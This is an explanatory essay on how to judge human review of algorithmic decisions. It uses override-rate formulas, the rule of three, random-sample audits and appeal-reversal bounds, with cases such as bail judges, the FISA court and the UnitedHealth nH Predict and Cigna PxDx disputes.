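Walton's figure refutes the simplest accusation, that the judges sign whatever the government sends them, but it doesn't show that their review was strict. An application would count as changed whether the government added a missing fact or the judge cut a surveillance order from a year to a month. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor quoted by the technology magazine CIO, called the number "practically useless" without more information about the kind of changes the court was demanding, and he doubted that the court was pushing very hard.

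Walton was cautious about the number. Most of the changes came out of informal conversations, and he wrote that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be "a judgment call". The court was also counting its own changes. It had only just begun counting, at a time when senators were asking about its work, and this may have affected how it behaved or what it counted. Walton thought the three months were typical, but he had no earlier statistics to compare them with.

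News reports then described the figure slightly differently. Texas Public Radio (2013) said the court had demanded changes to 24.4% of applications. CIO said the court had sent back 24.4% for revision and that most of the requested changes were substantive, which would make the share with substantive changes lower than Walton's 24.4%. Only the letter makes clear that 24.4% of applications ended up with substantive changes.

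Texas Public Radio also objected that the letter could suggest the court was cooperating too closely with the government. Walton said the court's staff talked to government lawyers every day and met them from once or twice a month to two or three times a week. This contact produces the changes Walton cited in the court's defence, but it also means the judges' staff help the government write applications the judges will approve. How worrying this is depends on whether the changes limit the surveillance or just improve the paperwork, and the 24.4% figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

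Walton also defended his court's approval rate by comparing it with the rate in ordinary criminal cases. From 2008 to 2012, American judges refused five of 13,593 applications for criminal wiretaps, or about 0.04%, so their approval rate was higher than his court's. He said those courts also look at drafts first. The comparison makes it unfair to single out the surveillance court for its approval rate, but both kinds of court could be too lenient.

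### Checklist for a published override rate

Readers can ask these questions about an override rate they see in a news article, an audit or a company's defence.

1. Who counted the overrides, and when? Reports often repeat a figure for years, so it is worth finding the original study and checking whether the software, the rules or the staff have changed since.
2. What is the rate a share of? It could be all of the system's outputs, only those that a person saw, or only those that ended in a decision. Cases that skipped review belong in a separate count.
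3. Which actions counted as overrides? An organisation may or may not include edits to the wording, requests for more information and cases that the reviewer passed to a colleague.
4. Did the count include changes made before the final output? Reviewers may have corrected the data and run the system again, or someone may have withdrawn the case after an objection. A log that keeps every version will show this.
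5. Could reviewers change the result in both directions? If they could only raise a score, the useful figure is how often they raised the scores that had room to go up.
6. Did an override take more work than an agreement? The simplest test is to do one of each and compare the time, the number of screens and the explanations required. It also matters whether managers penalised disagreement or set targets for following the software, as the American care-management company naviHealth reportedly did.
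7. How were the overrides distributed? The same 1% can mean that every reviewer occasionally disagrees, or that one reviewer often does and the rest never do. Rates for each reviewer and each type of case will show which it is.
8. Did anyone check the work at another stage? If so, the organisation should be able to say how often that check led to a change, and whether it came early enough to prevent the harm.

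## Can near-total agreement mean that the system is right?

It can. If software is wrong in one case out of 200 and a careful reviewer corrects every mistake, the override rate is 0.5%, close to the 0.58% in the Polish job centres. But a careless reviewer can have the same override rate with much less accurate software.

### The override formula

Reviewers override some outputs that are wrong and some that are right. The override rate therefore depends on three numbers:

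- the system error rate (e), which is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong
- the detection rate (d), which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides
- the false override rate (f), which is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides

Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong, so e is 10%. The reviewer overrides 60 of the wrong decisions (d = 60%) and 18 of the 900 right ones (f = 2%). That makes 78 overrides, or 7.8%. The general formula is:

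override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The table shows four combinations that all give an override rate of 0.5%. A review log contains that rate but none of the three numbers on the right of the table. The last column assumes that overriding a wrong output corrects it.

| System error rate (e) | Detection rate (d) | False override rate (f) | Override rate | Decisions still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
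| 0.5% | 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 5% | 0% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.56% | 0.5% | 10.5% |

The reviewer in the last row misses every error and changes only outputs that were right, so the review makes the decisions slightly worse. A log of a million cases would measure the override rate very precisely, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the rows, because the rate is 0.5% in all four.

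The log never gives a maximum for the system's error rate, but it gives a minimum if there are no false overrides, because a reviewer can't correct more errors than the system makes.

Researchers who study detection tasks call d the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models review recommendations, illustrates the terms with a reviewer that has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, that reviewer would override 60% of all recommendations, and about nine in ten of the overrides would be mistakes. A very suspicious reviewer can reject a wrong recommendation by accident, so the study also records whether the reviewer named the rule that the recommendation broke. An auditor could do the same with the reasons caseworkers write down for their overrides.

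### No overrides in 300 cases

With few cases, even a good reviewer may have no overrides by chance. Suppose a system is wrong in 1% of cases and an attentive reviewer catches 80% of its errors and never makes a false override. The chance of an override in any one case is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8%, so the chance of none in 300 cases is 0.992 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 9%. In 3,000 cases it is about one in 29 billion. (This assumes that the errors are scattered independently through the cases.)

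If an event never happens in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate p, which gives p ≈ 2.996 ÷ n when n is reasonably large. If a reviewer makes no overrides in 300 cases, their long-run override rate is therefore probably below 1%. If they make none in 3,000, it is probably below 0.1%.

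The 1% limit applies to the override rate, and the system's error rate could be much higher. An override rate below 1% means an error rate below 1.25% if the reviewer catches 80% of errors, but the error rate could be as high as 20% if the reviewer catches only 5%. Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a drug trial reports a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for such trials, but also advises researchers to check how thoroughly anyone looked for the effect.

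To judge whether a reviewer is attentive, an auditor can compare how likely an attentive and an inattentive reviewer would each be to produce the log. Suppose an inattentive reviewer catches only 5% of errors. With a 1% error rate, that reviewer has an 86% chance of no overrides in 300 cases, compared with 9% for the attentive one. The inattentive reviewer is therefore about 9.6 times as likely to produce this log, a figure called the likelihood ratio.

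| System error rate | Cases | Expected errors | Chance of no overrides, attentive | Chance of no overrides, inattentive | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 0.3 | 79% | 99% | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 | 9% | 86% | 9.5 |
| 1% | 300 | 3 | 9% | 86% | 9.6 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 30 | Almost 0% | 22% | Over 6 billion |

The second and third rows are nearly identical because the strength of the evidence depends on how many errors the reviewed cases contained. Three thousand cases from a very accurate system provide no more evidence than 300 from one that is wrong ten times as often.

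A likelihood ratio of 9.6 is not enough to show that the reviewer is probably inattentive, because that also depends on how common inattentive reviewers are. If 100 out of 1,000 reviewers are inattentive and all 1,000 review 300 cases each, about 86 of the inattentive reviewers and about 81 of the 900 attentive ones will have no overrides. An auditor who accused everyone without an override of inattention would be wrong nearly half the time.

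### When does a zero prove that nobody is reviewing?

Ghanem (2026) makes the much stronger claim, in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". The article is about AI systems that write, defend and test software, and it proposes ways to measure whether the people overseeing them are effective. Ghanem argues for this claim but reports no experiment that tests it.

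Near-total agreement is evidence of rubber-stamping when the reviewer has seen enough of the system's errors. Suppose an independent check shows that a system is wrong in 5% of cases, and the reviewer has approved all of 2,000 outputs. About 100 of those outputs were wrong. The rule of three also works for the detection rate, with the number of errors in place of the number of cases, so the reviewer's detection rate is probably below 3 ÷ 100, or 3%, which is too low for effective review.

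An attentive reviewer can have no overrides simply because they have handled too few cases. The chance of this falls below 5% after about 3 ÷ (e × d) cases, where e is the system's error rate and d is the share of errors the reviewer catches. For a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, that is 75 cases if the system is wrong 5% of the time, 375 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and 3,750 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. An auditor checking many reviewers needs more cases from each. If 20 reviewers who catch 80% of errors each handle 300 cases from a system with a 1% error rate, there is an 85% chance that at least one of them will have no overrides.

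The claim also fails if the reviewer can't see the errors. The caseworker in the cleaner's case could spot the returned deposit because it was on the bank statement. If the statement had listed it only as "transfer, £400", a caseworker who read every page could still have approved the refusal. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation about American food benefits, separates errors that a check could detect from those it couldn't. The second kind go undetected even when the simulation assumes perfect detection.

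Suppose a benefits system is wrong in 2% of claims, but nine out of ten of those errors come from facts that aren't in the file. A caseworker who catches every error visible in the file will override only 0.2% of the outputs, and has a 55% chance of no overrides in 300 cases. Which errors a caseworker could catch also depends partly on what the job allows. If caseworkers can telephone the claimant, one who sees an unexplained £400 and doesn't ask about it has skipped a check they could have made.

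Even visible errors may be harder to catch than an average suggests. Ghanem uses a software reliability model in which the maker and the checker tend to fail on the same difficult cases. In an example with 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, the system is wrong in 0.5% of the easy cases and 5.5% of the hard ones, or ten cases in total. The reviewer would miss 10% of errors in easy cases and 60% in hard ones. Averaged over all 1,000 cases, that is a 15% chance of missing an error. But more than half of the errors are in the hard cases, so the reviewer can expect to miss 3.75 of the ten, or 37.5%.

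A reviewer who catches no errors may still have read every file in full. A new employee might study each file for ten minutes and always conclude that the software is right. The employee's detection rate is zero, which is as bad for claimants as rubber-stamping, but the remedy is training or a different reviewer rather than a warning about clicking too fast. Ghanem lists competence separately from vigilance and suggests testing competence by having people do the task unaided.

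### More overrides, worse decisions

If a low override rate is suspicious, a high one might seem reassuring. But each false override turns a right decision into a wrong one. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

When a system is already accurate, it is hard for a reviewer to reduce the number of errors. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 80 of those but also overrides 1% of the 9,900 right decisions, which adds 99 errors. With the 20 errors the reviewer missed, there are now 119 wrong decisions, up from 100 before the review. The reviewer might still be worth having if the errors they caught were much more serious than those they introduced.

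#### Bail judges in an American city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who often overrode an algorithm when deciding whether to release or detain defendants before trial. The judges saw the algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation for each defendant. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

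The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. Under the usual argument about rubber-stamping, override rates this high would indicate independent review.

Finding out whether the overrides were right is harder. A defendant in jail can't miss court or commit a new offence outside, so nobody learns what would have happened if the judge had followed a recommendation to release. Angelova and colleagues got around this by comparing judges who saw similar defendants. The court assigned judges more or less by chance among defendants arrested at the same time and place, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers compared the judges' release and misconduct rates, extended the trend to a release rate of 100%, and estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if all had been released.

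They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would produce at any release rate. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge wouldn't look worse just for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. The overall figures show how this can happen. If judges had detained people at random, the misconduct rate among those released would have been about 14.7%, the same as if everyone had been released. The actual rate was 15.9%, so the judges tended to detain defendants who were less likely to commit misconduct than the ones they released.

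The finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure than the finding that 69% did worse than chance. In most of the researchers' alternative calculations, the share who did worse than the algorithm stayed between 85% and 98%. The share who did worse than chance varied from 41% to 92%, and fell to 8% when the researchers counted only releases without money bail. Some judges may have misjudged whether a defendant could pay the bail they set. Both findings also depend on the estimates for jailed defendants. Without them, the data would be compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues give the same 90% in the abstract of the version in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

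The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but nobody could have identified them from their override rates. Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they did. With only 62 judges, they could have missed a weak relationship. But the better and worse judges also overrode the algorithm at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar observable characteristics.

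The judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have, such as what a defence lawyer said at the hearing about a defendant's ties to the community. The worse judges were also more easily swayed by irrelevant events. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to override the algorithm and detain people with low risk scores, which would look like independent judgment in a log.

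#### Adjusting 63% of the estimates

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found something similar in an online experiment where they knew the right answer to every question. They asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles with details such as a student's favourite subject and family background, along with an estimate from a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's.

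For 108 participants, the estimate automatically became their answer. The other 184 could change it, and did so 63% of the time. The group that could change the estimate was slightly less accurate, with final answers off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that couldn't.

Participants also made their changes in the wrong places. Sele and Chugunova classified the least accurate quarter of the estimates as large errors. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the rest. As a rough illustration, treating only the large errors as wrong outputs gives e = 25%, d = 60% and f = 64%, and the formula produces the observed rate:

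0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.64 = 63%

Deciding by coin toss would have given good and bad estimates the same chance of being changed. These participants were slightly more likely to change the good ones, even though their override rate was over 100 times that of the Polish counsellors.

The study doesn't show that people can't supervise software, because its participants weren't experts, got no feedback and had only the information that the model had already used. The largest errors were presumably about students who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, which nothing on the screen would have revealed. A caseworker in a benefits office, by contrast, may have a bank statement that the software misread. Access to such information may also explain why the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, an example Green gives, overrode many of their tool's errors.

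### Checking a random sample

To find out which row of the first table describes a real office, someone has to measure the system's errors without relying on the reviewers who may have missed them. The most direct method is to decide a random sample of cases again:

1. Take all the overrides, if there are few enough, and a random sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system.
2. Hide the system's output and the first reviewer's decision.
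3. Give each file to an experienced person with enough time to decide it properly and permission to ask for missing information.
4. Compare the new decisions with the system's outputs.

The second step guards against automation bias. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

For example, an office has handled 10,000 cases with 50 overrides, so its override rate is 0.5%. The second check finds that 40 of the overrides corrected an error and ten were mistakes. Among 500 agreements chosen at random, it finds eight wrong outputs, or 1.6%. If the same is true of all 9,950 agreements, the first reviewers missed about 159 errors. The system was therefore wrong in about 199 cases, and the three unknowns can be calculated:

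- e = 199 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 2%
- d = 40 ÷ 199 ≈ 20%
- f = 10 ÷ 9,801 ≈ 0.1%

So the system is fairly accurate, but the reviewers catch only about a fifth of its errors. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only eight errors. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.6% runs from roughly 0.7% to 3.1%, which puts the detection rate between about 11% and 37%. Even so, this range rules out the possibility that agreement is high only because there is nothing to correct.

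Even if the second check found no errors among the 500 agreements, reviewers could still be missing most of the system's errors. The rule of three would put the rate of missed errors below 0.6%, which allows for up to about 60 missed errors across the office and a detection rate as low as 40%.

The sample has to be random. Appeals also uncover wrong decisions, but people who appeal are not typical of everyone who received one. An office that can't check 500 cases can measure the detection rate with less work by planting known errors in the queue.

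According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, Israeli intelligence staff got their 10% error figure for Lavender by checking a random sample by hand. The military then reportedly used that figure as a reason to check less. But you can't tell from a system's error rate whether the people approving its output catch the errors.

### What counts as wrong?

The error rate that second reviewers find can depend heavily on the standard they use to decide whether an output was right. The refusal of Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D claim was right by Cigna's list of diagnosis codes but wrong by medical need. Suppose an auditor checks 500 refusals like his and finds two wrong by the list but 60 wrong by medical need. The error rate is 0.4% by the list and 12% by medical need. If the doctors overrode 0.4% of the refusals, they may have caught every error by the first standard, but at most one in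 30 by the second.

Ghanem argues that no technical check can settle this kind of question. A check can compare an output with a written rule, but the people responsible for the system have to decide whether the rule is right. In a dispute about review, those people usually have a stake in the answer. An auditor can still report the error rate under each standard and how often two experts disagreed when they applied the same one. If the experts disagree in 5% of cases, a claim that the system is wrong in only 1% doesn't mean much.

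Predictions are also hard to judge, because later events can make a sensible prediction look wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the people it flags as likely to reoffend actually do so (its positive predictive value). This looks like clear evidence of rubber-stamping.

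The two figures don't quite prove that staff left flags on people who wouldn't reoffend, because the 18% reoffending rate applies only to the people whom RisCanvi flags, while the 96.8% agreement rate presumably covers everyone. In 1,000 assessments, staff would disagree with 32. If the system flagged 100 people, 82 of them wouldn't reoffend, and staff would have left at least 50 of those 82 flags in place. If it flagged only 30, about 25 wouldn't reoffend, and the 32 disagreements could in principle have covered them all.

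A flag also isn't necessarily wrong when the person doesn't reoffend. If 5% of all prisoners reoffended, a group in which 18% did would be more than three times as risky as average, and staff could reasonably agree that its members were high-risk. Similarly, roughly one in seven of the defendants whom the bail algorithm recommended for release would have missed court or been arrested again, but a judge who followed all of those recommendations would not have overlooked an error in one case out of seven.

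## What do reversals on appeal say about the first review?

Review times and override rates don't show whether the decisions were right, so critics often also quote the reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed. If reviewers spent seconds on each refusal, hardly ever disagreed with the software, and nine out of ten appeals succeeded, most of the refusals they approved would seem to have been wrong.

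Unlike a review log, an appeal provides a second decision on the same case. But people choose whether to appeal, and those who do may have much stronger or weaker cases than those who don't.

### Three insurers with the same reversal rate

In this invented example, three insurers each refuse 1,000 requests for treatment. At each, 115 patients appeal and 93 win, so the reversal rate is 81%.

| Insurer | Wrong refusals | Appeals against them | Right refusals | Appeals against them |
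|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 155 | 93 (60%) | 845 | 22 (3%) |
| B | 807 | 93 (12%) | 193 | 22 (11%) |
| C | 930 | 93 (10%) | 70 | 22 (31%) |

At insurer A, patients with a good case are far more likely to appeal, perhaps because their doctors tell them the refusal is a mistake. At insurer B, the strength of the case makes almost no difference. At insurer C, patients with a good case are the least likely to appeal, which could happen if they are also the sickest. All three would publish the same appeal figures, although one was wrong in about 16% of its refusals and another in 93%.

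### How many refusals were wrong?

The appeal figures do set limits. Let a be the share of refusals that patients appeal and r the share of those appeals that succeed. If the appeals reach the right result, a × r of all refusals were wrong and a × (1 − r) were right. Nobody has checked the remaining 1 − a. The lowest possible share of wrong refusals assumes that all the unchecked ones were right, and the highest assumes that they were all wrong:

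a × r ≤ share of refusals that were wrong ≤ 1 − a × (1 − r)

A higher reversal rate raises both limits equally, so the gap between them stays at 1 − a. When few people appeal, that gap is wide, and the reversal rate is weak evidence about refusals in general.

The best public figures are for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, America's federal health insurance for older people. Its insurers must report how they handle prior authorization requests. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, analyses these reports and finds that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The share of wrong refusals was therefore between 0.115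 × 0.807 = 9.3% and 1 − 0.115 × 0.193 = 97.8%, depending on how many of the refusals that weren't appealed were wrong.

About 380,000 of roughly 470,000 appeals succeeded. Those reversals are 81% of the appeals, 9% of the refusals and 0.7% of all the decisions. All three percentages are correct, but a critic will probably quote the 81% and an insurer the 0.7%.

Some of the reversals are also smaller than they sound. KFF counts an approval of 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions as a partial refusal, so an appeal that wins one more session could count as a partial reversal. These appeals go to the insurer that refused the request, so the 80.7% is the share of appeals in which insurers changed their own decisions.

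#### Narrowing the range

The most useful extra evidence is a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose independent experts decide 500 of these cases again and find that 100, or 20%, were wrongly refused. The share of all refusals that were wrong is then 9.3% + 88.5% × 20% = 27%. Sampling error gives a range of about 24% to 30%, far narrower than 9% to 98%.

Without a sample, researchers can compare groups in which different shares of people appeal. If patients mostly appeal the strongest cases, the reversal rate should fall as the share appealed rises. KFF's figures give mixed evidence. The share of Medicare Advantage refusals appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet more than 80% of appeals succeeded every year. This suggests that the extra appeals were about as strong as the others, and that the share of wrong refusals is well above 9%.

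In traditional Medicare in 2022, patients and suppliers appealed only 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. For non-emergency ambulance journeys, they appealed 19.6% of refusals and won 26.3% of the appeals. It looks as if people choose the strongest cases when they appeal fewer refusals. Kaiser, an insurer that generally runs its own hospitals, doesn't fit this pattern. It had the lowest appeal rate among the large Medicare Advantage insurers (1.6%) but also the lowest reversal rate (51.0%). These groups differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence either way.

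A better comparison would use hospitals that appeal on their patients' behalf. If some hospitals appeal every refusal and others only a few, the reversal rate at those that appeal every refusal would not depend on which patients chose to appeal. It would still apply only to the kinds of patients those hospitals treat.

### Reversals that don't show a careless review

KFF notes that a reversal can mean the original request lacked the required documents. A reviewer who read every page of an incomplete file and refused the request may have made the right decision on the evidence available. If the patient's doctor later sends the missing scan and the appeal succeeds, the case still counts toward the reversal rate.

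Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test is a partial example. The independent reviewer relied on his medical record rather than the two codes, so the reversal suggests that PxDx collected too little information. The reversal doesn't show whether the doctor who signed the refusal compared the codes properly.

The patient's condition can also change between reviews. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth describes the case of Glennette Kell, a plaintiff who was in a nursing facility after emergency leg surgery. On 27 September 2023, an independent review organisation decided that it was too early to stop paying for her care. On 10 October, the same organisation decided that she no longer needed it. She still couldn't walk, and she thinks the second decision was wrong. But needs can change in two weeks, so opposite results on appeal don't prove that either one was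 a mistake.

An insurer may also give in because fighting the appeal would cost more than paying. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when a case reaches a federal administrative law judge. If so, those reversals show that the company was unwilling to contest the appeals, and nobody had to decide whether the original refusals were right.

A reversal is the best evidence about the first review when someone reads the same file and reaches a different conclusion. The original *Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth alleges what may be such a case. Dale Tetzloff was in nursing care after a stroke, and the company stopped paying for it after 20 days. After his second appeal, one of the company's doctors "finally reviewed" his medical records and agreed that he needed more time. If the company already had those records when it first refused, somebody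 either hadn't read them or had misjudged them.

An appeals record should therefore include the reason for each reversal. Suppose 80 out of 100 appeals succeed, 60 because of new documents, 8 because the insurer gave in and 12 on the original file alone. The reversal rate is 80%, but only those last 12 are direct evidence against the first reviewers, and some of them may be cases on which two careful doctors would disagree.

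### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known pair of appeal figures comes from *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the lawsuit that Kell and Tetzloff's estate joined. The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The plaintiffs say the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar patients in a database of six million. It then predicts how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital and the date the patient should go home.

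Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. His leg had to heal for weeks before he could start physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing care from 1 July and stopped on 20 July, saying that more days were not medically necessary. His family appealed repeatedly and lost. They paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth didn't review the therapist's notes, which recorded weakness and limited movement, and that it lets nH Predict determine when payment stops.

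UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions and bases them on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. In court, it maintains that its medical directors make the decisions to refuse care.

#### Where the 90% and the 0.2% come from

The plaintiffs claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", and that UnitedHealth uses it anyway because only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, out of 100,000 refusals, 200 patients would appeal, 180 would win and 20 would lose, and nobody would have checked the other 99,800. Even if both figures were exact, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, so the tool could still be almost always right.

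Neither figure measures nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege the 90% "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they expect to find evidence later, and they cite no source for it. They also combine the results of UnitedHealth's internal appeals with those of appeals heard by federal judges, which come several stages later and involve far fewer patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and adds that the figure appears to relate to Medicare Advantage insurers in general.

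The 0.2% comes from a KFF study of a different kind of insurance, the plans that people bought through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. Customers of those marketplaces are mostly too young for Medicare. KFF's figure for Medicare Advantage in 2024 is more than 50 times as high.

The 90% may still be close to the true reversal rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the insurers, cites federal investigators who looked at refused stays in skilled nursing facilities. About 95% of the appealed refusals ended in approval, as did 97% of those naviHealth had processed. These figures are much better evidence for the plaintiffs because they concern the right kind of care and the right company. But they cover only appealed refusals, and calculating an error rate would require knowing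 what happened to the patients who didn't appeal.

Of Lokken, Kell and the next three plaintiffs in the amended complaint, only Kell and Darlene Buckner won a formal appeal, and Kell then lost the next one. That is well below 90%, but it doesn't refute the 90% figure, because patients who win quickly have less reason to sue.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) mentions evidence that doesn't depend on who appeals. A Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to suspect that the new process changed the decisions, but it can't show how many of the extra refusals were wrong, or whether the tool, the staff or a change in policy caused them. UnitedHealth gave the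 court evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. A refusal or reversal rate that includes those hospitals therefore covers decisions in which the tool had no part.

### When managers limit disagreement

The plaintiffs claim that naviHealth staff had to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the number of days nH Predict projected, and that the company disciplined or dismissed people who deviated from the projections. They cite a November 2023 report by the health news site STAT that naviHealth had set its staff a target for these stays. HEALTH CARE un-covered attributes the 1% target to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023. UnitedHealth denies the plaintiffs' allegation.

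It isn't clear whether the 1% limit applied to each patient or to the average. For one patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so staff could not have added even one day. A limit on the average would be slightly less strict. Across 100 such patients, with a predicted total of 2,000 days, staff could add 20 days in all, such as five extra days for each of four patients.

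Suppose the tool's prediction is five days too short for 20 of those 100 patients and right for the other 80. A very careful employee might identify all 20 errors but, under the average limit, could correct only four of them unless they sent other patients home too early to make up the difference. The override rate would be 4% and the detection rate would appear to be 20%, the same as for an employee who noticed only four of the errors.

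A low override rate is then poor evidence of what the staff thought, because they may only have been obeying the limit. It is no evidence that the tool was accurate, and it can't show that anyone was inattentive. But the limit is stronger evidence of rubber-stamp review than any override rate, because meaningful human involvement requires the authority to disagree. These employees would not have had that authority, however long they spent on each file.

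A limit like this also affects appeals. If staff can see that a patient needs five more days but aren't free to grant them, the patient has to appeal and will often win. The reversal rate will then be high even though the first review found the error.

An auditor could check the records for signs that the target affected staff decisions. If staff changed predictions much more often before the target took effect than after, or if their totals cluster just inside 1%, the target was probably limiting their changes. Their notes may also describe patients who needed longer than the company approved.

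Some of these records may become available. The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents from November 2017 onward on the performance reviews, pay and discipline of its care coordinators and medical directors. The company had offered such records only for medical directors. The coordinators matter because they recommend how much care patients should get. If they also decide which cases reach a doctor, a limit on their recommendations could affect the result even when the doctor is free to disagree.

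### The lawsuit so far

The plaintiffs sued on 14 November 2023. Clough (2025), in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*, reported that on 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the breach of contract claims to continue. He dismissed most of the others because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The remaining question is much like the main one in the Cigna case. UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims, and the plaintiffs have to show that it broke this promise by using nH Predict.

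UnitedHealth asked the court to decide first whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused, so the plaintiffs can also collect evidence about other patients. The March 2026 order entitles them to documents about how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and how its internal AI Review Board supervised it. They will not get the source code or the underlying data, so it would be harder to test the tool's accuracy directly. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

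No court has yet ruled on whether the 90% figure is accurate, and none has let the plaintiffs represent other patients. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and said the case should be ready for trial by around 6 December 2027. These dates may change. According to the minutes of a hearing on 1 September 2026, she extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable.

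### The letter to Cigna

In May 2023, the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Cigna about PxDx, as Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in their follow-up. The committee cited the high share of Medicare Advantage appeals that succeed and suggested that PxDx might be making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover. Cigna estimated in its own documents that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

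Suppose patients appealed 5% of the 300,000 refusals and won 80% of those appeals. That makes 15,000 appeals and 12,000 reversals, so between 4% and 99% of the refusals were wrong. The 12,000 patients who won got their claims paid, but the committee was worried about patients who were wrongly refused and never appealed. There could be anywhere from none to 285,000 of them.

The 80% figure may not apply to PxDx. Someone facing a nursing home bill of $12,000 a month has more reason to appeal a doubtful case than someone with a $350 laboratory bill. Bills that doctors resubmit with a different diagnosis code don't count as appeals. To support its suspicion, the committee needed Cigna's own appeal results and a check of the denials nobody appealed.

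The figure of 90% of refusals overturned on appeal comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. Accounts of Cigna's 1.2 seconds sometimes wrongly apply it to Cigna's PxDx refusals.

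## How can an auditor find out whether reviewers would catch an error?

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, an auditor needs outputs known to be wrong, whether or not the reviewers noticed. A software fault may have produced some by accident, or the auditor can plant them. The auditor can also have someone decide a sample of cases again, or ask reviewers for their own decision before they see the software's. Appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody contests, and reviewers who catch every error can have the same override rate as those who catch hardly any.

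### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them software that uses county records on the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's estimated risk of being placed in care outside the home scores 18 or more, the software flags the call for investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

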